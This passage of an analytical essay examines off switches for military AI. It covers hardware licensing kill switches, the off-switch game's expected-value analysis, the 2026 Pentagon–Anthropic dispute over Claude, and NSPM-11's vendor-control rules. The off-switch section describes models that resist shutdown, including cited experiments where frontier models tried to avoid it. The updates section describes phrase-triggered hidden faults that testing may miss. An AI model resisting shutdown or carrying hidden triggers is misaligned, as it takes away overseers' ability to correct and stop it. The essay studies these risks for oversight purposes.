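The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a generator failure would disable a field unit's AI until a new licence arrived. The same feature makes cutting the power a more effective emergency measure, because nobody could restart the chips without permission.

An enemy could attack the licensing authority instead of the chips. Stealing the signing keys would let the enemy license every chip indefinitely, which would make the switch useless. If the enemy destroyed every copy of the keys instead, the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie's remedies include backup keys at several sites, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign. The signing rule makes misuse harder, but it also means a unit has to reach more people in a crisis.

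Giving the unit its own signing key would solve the communications problem, but the unit could renew its own licences, so the lock would restrain it no better than the Minuteman lock restrained missile crews.

Cruder versions could arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that a firmware update could add licensing to some existing chips within a year, though an attacker with physical access might defeat it. A chip can also slow down, rather than stop, when its licence expires. Ansari mentions a RAND proposal to cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. That would stop a large model, and the headquarters that relied on it, from doing much useful work.

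Ansari thinks off switches built into the hardware still need research and development. He cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that they would take another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, when he wrote, they would become common between late 2031 and 2034. He expects the strongest objection to be political, because many countries will refuse to buy chips that a foreign government can disable.

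Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, opposes built-in off switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company has a commercial interest in this, since foreign customers might buy from other companies, but its security argument is close to the one Strategic Air Command made against destruct commands on missiles. Petrie's many blocks make it hard to keep a chip running without permission, but they do not help the chip's owner if the licensing authority is captured or turns hostile.

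Congress has not tried to overcome this resistance. The version of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga offered in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) does not direct the commerce secretary to require a "kill switch" or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Eastland reported in December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act is meant to track exported chips so that they do not reach China, and it would give the Pentagon no new way to stop a model in its own data centres.

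### Destroying the hardware

Some designs include a permanent off switch. Ansari describes chips, sealed in tamper-proof enclosures, that would blow microscopic fuses and never work again if someone tried to break in. A garrison about to lose its base might want this, for the same reason that planners in 1962 proposed safes that would destroy the arming plugs of nuclear bombs.

Destroying the hardware is a poor response to a misbehaving model. Cutting the power stops the same programs, and staff can reverse it if they were wrong. Destruction is more useful than cutting the power only when people expect to lose physical control of the machines or to be unable to keep the power off. Copies of the model elsewhere would survive. If the hardware is destroyed by fuses, an enemy who found a way to set them off could destroy scarce equipment without entering the building.

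### The off-switch game

These designs all act on the machine from outside. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether designers could also give a machine a reason to leave its switch alone. A machine can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. If it works towards a fixed goal that it cannot reach while switched off, disabling the switch improves its chances.

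In the off-switch game, the machine has three options for a possible action. It can take the action at once, bypassing the human, it can switch itself off, or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

Let *u* be the action's value to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. If the machine decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[*u*], 0), the larger of the average value of *u* and 0. A rational human who knows *u* will allow the action when *u* is positive and stop it when *u* is negative, so deferring gives E[max(*u*, 0)]. This is never smaller than max(E[*u*], 0), because max(*u*, 0) is always at least as large as both *u* and 0. The machine gains by deferring because the human's decision reflects information the machine lacks.

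For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a rational human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops every bad action.

But the human may decide wrongly. Let *e* be the chance of this, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, which simplifies to 6 − 14*e*. With an error rate of 0.2, deferring is worth 3.2 and is still the best choice. If the error rate is above about 0.43, deferring is worth less than zero, and the machine would do better to switch itself off.

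The result also depends on the probability the machine assigns to the action being good. The next table varies this probability and keeps the same two values, +10 and −20.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring, *e* = 0.1 | Deferring, *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

A machine that is 90% sure its action is right should defer to a human who errs one time in ten, but not to one who errs one time in five. If it is certain, it should defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this last point in general, and gave the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The danger is that a machine can be certain but wrong, and would then refuse to let even a competent officer switch it off.

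Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The basic game also ignores the human's time. If waiting for an answer took away 4 units of value in the example above, deferring to a human with an error rate of 0.2 would be worth −0.8 instead of 3.2. Waiting is dangerous in missile defence, and it would use up much of the time that the Army hopes to save with its cyber agents.

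The original paper also makes an optimistic assumption about human error, that people mostly go wrong when little depends on the decision. The Patriot crews of 2003 made their worst mistakes when lives were at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the theory to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might have, on the grounds that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. The machine's best choice still depends on how good the human's decisions are.

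Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with another way to learn what the human wants could have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Even without another way to learn, the machine has less reason to defer as it learns more, because the benefit of deferring comes entirely from its uncertainty about what the human wants.

The most serious objection is that the game assumes the machine is trying to do what is best for the human. If training has given it another aim, the human's decision to stop it is not evidence about whether the action serves that aim, so the proof does not apply. Ma and Forzani cite experiments in which frontier models tried to avoid being shut down. A military would therefore be unwise to rely on a machine's willingness to stop without also having a switch that works from outside the machine.

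Even a machine with the right goal gains nothing from deferring to an operator who approves everything. Suppose a headquarters depends so heavily on its planning system that it never rejects a proposal. In the original example, the bad actions would go ahead with the good ones, and the value of deferring would fall from 6 to −2, the same as if the machine had never asked. A machine that took this into account would do best to switch itself off, which is probably the outcome the headquarters would least want.

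## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its units to stop using Claude while US forces were at war with Iran. The order followed a contract dispute with Anthropic, which builds Claude, and nobody claimed that the model had escaped anyone's control. But officials still had to decide how quickly to give up a model they relied on, and who could keep using Anthropic's products.

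### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on platforms that Anthropic's partners run. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

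Claude Gov had looser limits than the public version. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its other lawsuit, the public version may refuse to work with classified material, so the company trained Claude Gov to handle it. Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that list forbidden uses, was also less strict for the Pentagon. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyze foreign intelligence. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

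Claude's most sensitive known use was in Maven, the targeting system supplied by Palantir. Maven analyses intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. An unconfirmed figure of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign has circulated, but it would not show how many of them Claude helped to find or how carefully people checked them. Al Jazeera reported that US forces had also used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

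### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of the model. Senior officials told the New York Times that Anthropic had given them 25 pages of restrictions. After months of talks, only the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons remained. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

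Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not drop the last two restrictions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with large amounts of data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

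Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that used them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label about an hour later and signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and its negotiator, sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

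Michael's main complaint about vendor contracts was that a supplier's terms could interfere with an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban, which he saw as an "approval role" in operational decisions. Anthropic denied seeking such a role and proposed contract language that disclaimed any veto, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought anything beyond its usage policy. But if the meeting went as Michael described, his objection was reasonable, because an officer who has to call a company before acting does not have full control of the operation.

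He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that the record does not show what the executive's concern was, and that before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei told it he did not object to that use.

In November Michael gave CNBC a broader list of complaints, including that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so a product they cannot use for their work is a risk to the supply chain. The terms he described may have been in the original 25 pages. By February only the two bans were in dispute, so his list does not describe the terms the talks collapsed over.

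### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that the law in her case covers covert sabotage, and that a company doesn't become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

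The second case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a financial risk to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors therefore could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

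In May, the judges asked more about the model than about the company. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

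On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require proof of bad intent. For them it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Part of their evidence was that Claude had turned down questions from one agency's researchers. They also cited a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had given both points less weight, because Anthropic had helped to resolve the refusals and Amodei had said he did not object to the operation.

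On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, even though Lin struck down the other one.

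### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

In a memorandum of 2 March giving the government's reasons for the label, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic replied that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". Once it delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic's staff cannot log in, read the prompts, or change or stop the model. A deployed copy's weights are fixed, so it does not drift. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

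The government offered Lin no evidence against this, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that Anthropic might instead "poison" a future version. In Washington, the government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

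The table separates the Pentagon's fears by what would have to happen for each to come true.

| Fear | Could Anthropic do it on a classified network? | How the Pentagon could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops the running model | Not without access to the network | Inspect connections, accounts and access logs |
| Anthropic alters the running model | Not without access to the network | Compare the weights with the approved file |
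| A new version contains a hidden fault | Yes, before delivery | Test it, though tests can miss rare faults |
| The model refuses a task because of its training | Yes, through choices made before delivery | Rehearse with realistic tasks |
| The contract forbids a use | Yes, but Anthropic cannot block the use | Read the contract |

The first two rows depend on where the model runs. On a classified network, the Pentagon or the contractor that runs the computers holds the power to stop or change the model. Anthropic's evidence covers only its own access, so another company may still be able to switch Claude off. Some Anthropic engineers with security clearances might also work on a deployed model, but Anthropic says they would need the Pentagon's permission and supervision.

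Anthropic's answer should reassure a commander who fears interference, but it also means the company cannot help in an emergency unless somebody asks it to. If Claude started to damage systems on a classified network, Anthropic would not see it and could not stop it. The operator and its contractors would have to notice the problem and act by themselves.

Updates are the more serious weakness, because testing cannot prove that a model has no hidden fault. Suppose a new version goes badly wrong on one prompt in 100,000, at random. Testers who try 10,000 prompts have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If the military sends the model a million prompts, it should expect about ten failures. A saboteur could make the fault much harder to find by having it appear only after a particular phrase. Keeping the old version avoids the risk of new faults, but adversaries who update may gain an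 advantage.

These risks apply to every vendor. Lin wrote that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

Refusals are easier to test for, and they are probably the most realistic way for a vendor's choices to affect an operation. A trained refusal is part of the weights, so it works even on an isolated network. In 2025 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Waiting for a fix like that might not be tolerable in a battle. Commanders can reduce the risk by testing the model on realistic tasks in advance, though they cannot test every task.

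An "all lawful uses" clause would not remove any of the technical risks in the table. A vendor could sign the clause and still sabotage its model, and an honest vendor's model could still refuse a task by mistake. The government's statements on this point conflict. In March it told the California court that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted the clause, but it later argued in the same court that Anthropic might secretly alter the model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights.

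### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected leaders and the officers under them answer to the public for how the country fights, while a company answers mainly to its owners. Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use the missiles it makes. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, institute fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

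Thayer's point about embedding holds even without a remote switch. Once a headquarters has built its work around a model, the vendor can pressure the headquarters by withholding the next version or declining to renew the contract. If several vendors each have their own list of forbidden uses, a commander whose system combines their models may also have to obey all the lists at once.

Anthropic's best argument is that the maker of a model knows things about it that the buyer does not. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft manufacturer likewise publishes a maximum load without taking command of the air force, and a general who ignores the limit may lose the aircraft. Before 2003, the Army trusted the Patriot missile system's automatic mode too much, despite John Hawley's warning.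 Amodei also said he knew of no case where the restrictions had obstructed an operation.

In October, seventeen former national security officials urged the appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that companies will be reluctant to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted.

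Anthropic's expertise as Claude's maker supports the ban on autonomous weapons better than the ban on mass surveillance. Anthropic and the Pentagon could test whether Claude selects targets reliably and argue about the results. Whether a government should use AI to watch its citizens is mainly a political question, on which Anthropic has no special authority, although it can decline to sell its model for that purpose. Even on weapons, neither side can judge the risk well without the other, because Anthropic cannot see how Claude performs on classified work and the Pentagon cannot see everything that training did to the model.

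A vendor's expertise is also a better reason to let it warn about a system's risks than to let it decide how the system is used. If Anthropic had published the conditions under which Claude fails, the Pentagon could have accepted or rejected the risk openly. But Amodei wanted a binding assurance, which a warning could not provide.

### Removing Claude

Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, blocked access on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

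The Pentagon gave its units 180 days, from the memorandum's date of 5 March to 1 September. It planned to keep using a product for six months during a war after declaring its maker a threat to national security. The Pentagon's size and the time that security approvals take may explain some of the difference from civilian agencies. But Hegseth said the six months were for "a seamless transition", which suggests that an immediate stop would have been disruptive. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

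In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove all Anthropic products from the software in their weapons and control systems by 1 September or put their Pentagon business at risk. Within a month it told them to "stand by", meaning they did not have to remove anything for the moment. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes this as a sign of Hegseth's dilemma in wanting to punish Anthropic without handicapping the military. The Air Force's notice linked any further change to the litigation, and a Pentagon official called the pause temporary. Legal uncertainty alone might therefore explain the pause, even if the military did not depend on Claude.

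Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it does not rely on any single language model for any part of its work. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had made a mistake by depending too heavily on a single AI developer, even one that seemed ahead of its competitors.

In August officials said that nearly all the military systems that had used Claude Gov had switched to other frontier models, and that Maven no longer used Anthropic's tools. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply chain work and the uses Anthropic had refused. He did not rule out other uses. No independent check of these claims is public, but if they are broadly right, the military replaced a model inside its targeting system during a war.

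Obtaining a substitute was probably quicker than adapting to it. An official said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Users still have to learn how the new model fails and change the procedures they built around the old one.

### The NSA keeps Mythos

On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Pentagon had barred itself from using a product that could be a powerful cyberweapon. A former administration official told the New York Times that "panic set in."

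The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it received permission to use versions of Mythos on what officials called an "experimental" basis. It used them to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing faults in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. A senior official who had recently left the government said that ending the tests would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon's AI chief used the same phrase about slowing AI development.

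Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government was handling it. This allowed the Pentagon to keep calling Anthropic a supply chain risk while one of its agencies, the NSA, used the company's newest model. The two positions may be legally compatible, since the NSA was testing the model under its own controls, but they are hard to reconcile as judgments about risk. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael had said that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic was hostile.

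Mythos was also too new for the NSA to have built years of work around it. Anthropic announced it in April, so the officials who wanted to keep it were worried mainly about what they would miss in future. Dependence can evidently begin before a system is in routine use, if people who have tried it believe an adversary will soon have something similar. The exception also went to a model whose value lies in breaking into computers. That ability would give the operators of such a model an urgent reason to stop it if it got out of control, but would also make them reluctant to lose it.

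### What the removal suggests about switching off

The Pentagon stopped using Claude where it could substitute another frontier model, and it kept Mythos where officials thought a substitute would be much worse. This pattern fits the idea that dependence makes people less willing to switch a system off, but it would look much the same if officials had never believed Anthropic was dangerous.

Lin took the second view because she thought the continued negotiations and the interest in Mythos were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. If she was right, officials saw little risk in keeping Claude for another six months, and their patience is no evidence of how they would treat a real danger. If they did believe Michael's warnings, they judged that losing Claude at once would do more harm than continuing to depend on a supplier they considered hostile. The public record does not show whether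 they believed the warnings.

Claude was working, and its operators could stop it at any time. It did not hide from them or resist removal. Its maker had offered to help with the transition, and officials could choose their own timetable. If an AI system were causing visible harm, commanders would have a much stronger reason to act and might well move faster, but they would have less time to prepare a replacement. They might have two days, for example, instead of the 180 days the Pentagon allowed itself for Claude.

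The Pentagon could replace Claude with other frontier models because its dispute was with one company. If a problem came from a weakness that frontier models share, another vendor's model would not be a safe substitute, and commanders would have to choose between using a system they no longer trusted and working without one.

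## The 2026 presidential memorandum on who may disable a military AI system

On 5 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in two courts, President Trump signed a memorandum meant to stop vendors from cutting off the AI systems that troops use. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. It doesn't mention Anthropic or Claude. But in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 autonomous weapons directive, both connect it to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

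### The vendor rule

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to block the use of, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

The rule is about what a vendor is able to do, so a contract that forbids a vendor to use an off switch is not enough, because the vendor still has the switch. If an agency sends its requests to a model on the vendor's own computers, the vendor can always stop answering. To remove that ability, the agency has to run its own copy of the model. Even then, the cloud contractor that operates the machines, which is also a company, can cut the power. Full compliance would require government-run data centres for every system the troops depend on, so agencies will probably settle for contracts and tighter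 control of access. In late October the Pentagon ordered a study of vendor access to classified networks, which suggests that officials did not yet know exactly what each company could do there.

The wording is also ambiguous. The phrase about knowledge and approval directly follows "materially modify", so it might apply only to modifications. In that case, no vendor could hold the power to disable a system, even with official permission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies the condition to disabling, degrading and modifying. This reading is more practical because an agency may want to give a vendor advance approval to stop a model in an emergency.

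The memorandum also does not define what it means to "depend on" a system. Staff can start by using a model to edit memos and later use it to plan supply runs, and nobody has to sign anything when losing it would begin to matter. An agency that applies the rule only once it depends on a system may have signed the contract years earlier on the vendor's terms.

It is also unclear whether a model's trained refusals count. A vendor that trains its model to refuse certain tasks has arguably prevented the system's use for those tasks, and officials may not learn of a refusal until someone encounters it. If refusals count, the rule affects how companies train their models as well as who can access a running copy.

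### How the memorandum defines control

Section 2(c) also requires AI systems to be "steerable" and "controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to watch how a system runs and what results it produces, and to take "corrective action as needed".

Suppose a model plans fuel deliveries. Officers who get it to prioritize forward units over rear bases have steered it. If they then see in the delivery records that it is sending trucks down a closed road, and they turn the trucks back, they have controlled it. The definition of steerability does not specify who shapes the model. For a frontier model, the vendor does most of the shaping in training, and the military later adds its own instructions or further training.

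The definition of controllability does not mention stopping a system, and it sets no time limit. "Corrective action" presumably includes shutting a system down, and Nguyen reads the standard that way, describing a system that is "severable the moment it goes wrong". But officers who checked the delivery records every Friday and corrected mistakes on Monday could claim to meet the definition, even though the fuel had gone to the wrong place days earlier. The "governable" principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 is clearer because it requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system.

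The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance, lost data or spilled data. The published text never uses the term again, so it doesn't make anyone responsible for this work, although a classified annex due by early September may do so. The definition would also be a poor fit for an AI agent that competently did something nobody had authorised, because that need not involve degraded performance or lost or spilled data.

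Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use at every level of command. The published text establishes who must not be able to disable the system without approval, but leaves the agencies to decide which commanders or agency heads may order a shutdown during an operation. It also does not require a unit to have another way of doing the system's work.

### Ending contracts and granting exceptions

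As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They can end a contract for default, when the company has broken it, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants it. The rule also covers subcontractors, which matters because Claude reached classified networks through another company, Palantir.

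One emergency shutdown would hardly be a pattern, but a vendor that stopped a faulty model twice might worry that officials would see one, especially if they disagreed that the faults were serious. Ending the contract does not switch the model off. A copy on government computers keeps running if the licence allows it, so the penalty hurts the vendor first and the military unit later, when its copy needs an update or a repair.

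Agencies may grant exceptions of up to one year where a relationship is necessary for national security. Grounds include operational imperatives, testing and evaluation, sharing threat intelligence, and other mission-critical uses. The agency head must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The NSA's "experimental" use of Anthropic's Mythos model is the kind of arrangement the testing exception describes. The memorandum does not rule out renewing an exception, so agencies could come to treat renewal as a yearly formality.

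Allowing exceptions is sensible, since forcing a unit to drop a working system in wartime might do more damage than the vendor would. But the case for an exception gets stronger as dependence grows. The government will therefore find it hardest to enforce the rule against the vendors it relies on most, who are also the most able to disrupt an operation.

### Rapid adoption and what it does to control

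Agencies must also make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. They had until 3 October to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had the same deadline for submitting standard methods for testing AI systems, which the White House would then review. Agencies could therefore have new buying procedures in place before the testing methods were agreed.

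Buying from several vendors makes each one easier to drop, because a department with a second model already installed can stop using the first without stopping work. But each extra vendor adds models to test. Suppose four vendors each release a new version every three months, and the military wants every version on three networks. That requires 48 approvals a year. If each approval takes one team two weeks, the work will fill nearly all of two teams' time, and commanders waiting for a better model will press them to go faster. Skipping some versions would reduce the work but leave troops without the newest models.

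The memorandum also orders agencies to set up exchanges for data and models that people can access from several separately protected networks. Sharing can improve safety because one agency can test a model thoroughly and the others need not repeat the work. But it also spreads any fault the testers miss, and an order to withdraw the model must reach every network that has a copy. Withdrawal would be much easier if, from the start, agencies kept a register of where each model has gone.

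The memorandum also helps testers by calling for a test range for national security uses of AI, a plan for more computing capacity, and research into controllability, though the range and the research depend on funding from Congress. The extra computing capacity could also let a unit keep a spare model running, unless commanders used all of it for the main one.

### The 2024 memorandum it replaced

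NSPM-11 rescinds President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. The older memorandum's full title, as given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, includes the aim of "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence." According to Nguyen, the Biden framework sent frontier models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body, for voluntary testing and promoted shared international norms. The new approach moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract.

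Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum is a move towards caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to putting adoption first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees more caution, at least compared with the Trump administration's earlier policy. He points to the testing requirements, the limits on contractors and an executive order of 2 June, under which the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and developers may volunteer them for government review before release. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Horowitz finds more continuity than change, because both presidents wanted people in the chain of command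 to answer for how the military uses AI. He doubts whether people will trust this White House to apply its own rules.

Klare and Small Wars Journal can both be right about much of what they dispute, because NSPM-11 is stricter with vendors and directs agencies to move faster.

The White House also blames NSM-25 for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies", which is only partly fair. Claude reached government networks under Biden, but the Pentagon began using Claude's national security version in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. The Pentagon also signed contracts with four frontier AI companies in 2025, but evidently still depended mainly on one model where it mattered most.

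### Faults that the vendor sees first

The vendor rule protects a commander from a company that wants to stop an operation, whether out of principle, in a contract dispute or under pressure from a foreign government. It also protects against a criminal or spy who breaks into the vendor's systems, because the vendor has no off switch for them to use.

But a vendor often has the best chance of noticing that something is wrong. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in ten million requests. A company that handles 100 million requests a day from its commercial customers will see about ten such mistakes daily. A military command that makes 100,000 requests a day will see one about every 100 days, and may take it for a user's error. (The comparison works less well if the military has its own version of the model, with faults the public version lacks.)

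A vendor that hosts the model could stop it within minutes of finding a fault, but under the new rule it must first find the right official and get approval, unless it already has approval. It also needs approval for a repair that materially changes the system. The rule makes the most difference to systems that vendors host themselves. It changes little on isolated networks, because Anthropic says it already had no way to stop Claude there.

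As with the missile destruct commands discussed earlier, removing the vendor's switch lowers *q*, the chance that somebody uses it wrongly, but it may also lower *s*, the chance of stopping a real malfunction in time. In the earlier illustrative figures, *s* is 0.9, *q* is 0.01 and wrongful use causes a loss of 50. The vendor's switch then has an expected benefit of 0.9 and an expected loss of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.4. If only the government has a switch and *q* falls to 0.002, the expected loss falls to 0.1. The government then does better without the vendor's switch only if it can stop more than half of all malfunctions in time by itself.

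An agency can raise its own *s* by getting the vendor's warnings quickly. The published text neither forbids nor requires such warnings. The memorandum proposes partnerships with "willing" companies to share threat intelligence and attack each other's systems in exercises. These partnerships might carry warnings about faults, though their main purpose is to protect American models from theft and copying. An agency could also approve a limited emergency power in advance, such as letting the vendor pause one agent for ten minutes while a duty officer decides what to do. An enemy who captured that power could cause trouble, but much less than with a switch for the whole service.

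### Stop, freeze, roll back and continue

The strongest reply to worries about losing the vendor's off switch is that the government should have better ones of its own. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that, for mission-critical AI, the government needs both the contractual and the technical authority to halt the system, freeze it at a version officials have approved, roll it back to an earlier one, and keep essential work going if the vendor relationship breaks down. The table shows what each would probably require.

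| Power | What the government would need | What it would not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Access to every running copy, and an officer with authority to give the order | Programs an agent has already started |
| Freeze | Its own copy of the weights, and the right to refuse updates | Known faults in the frozen version |
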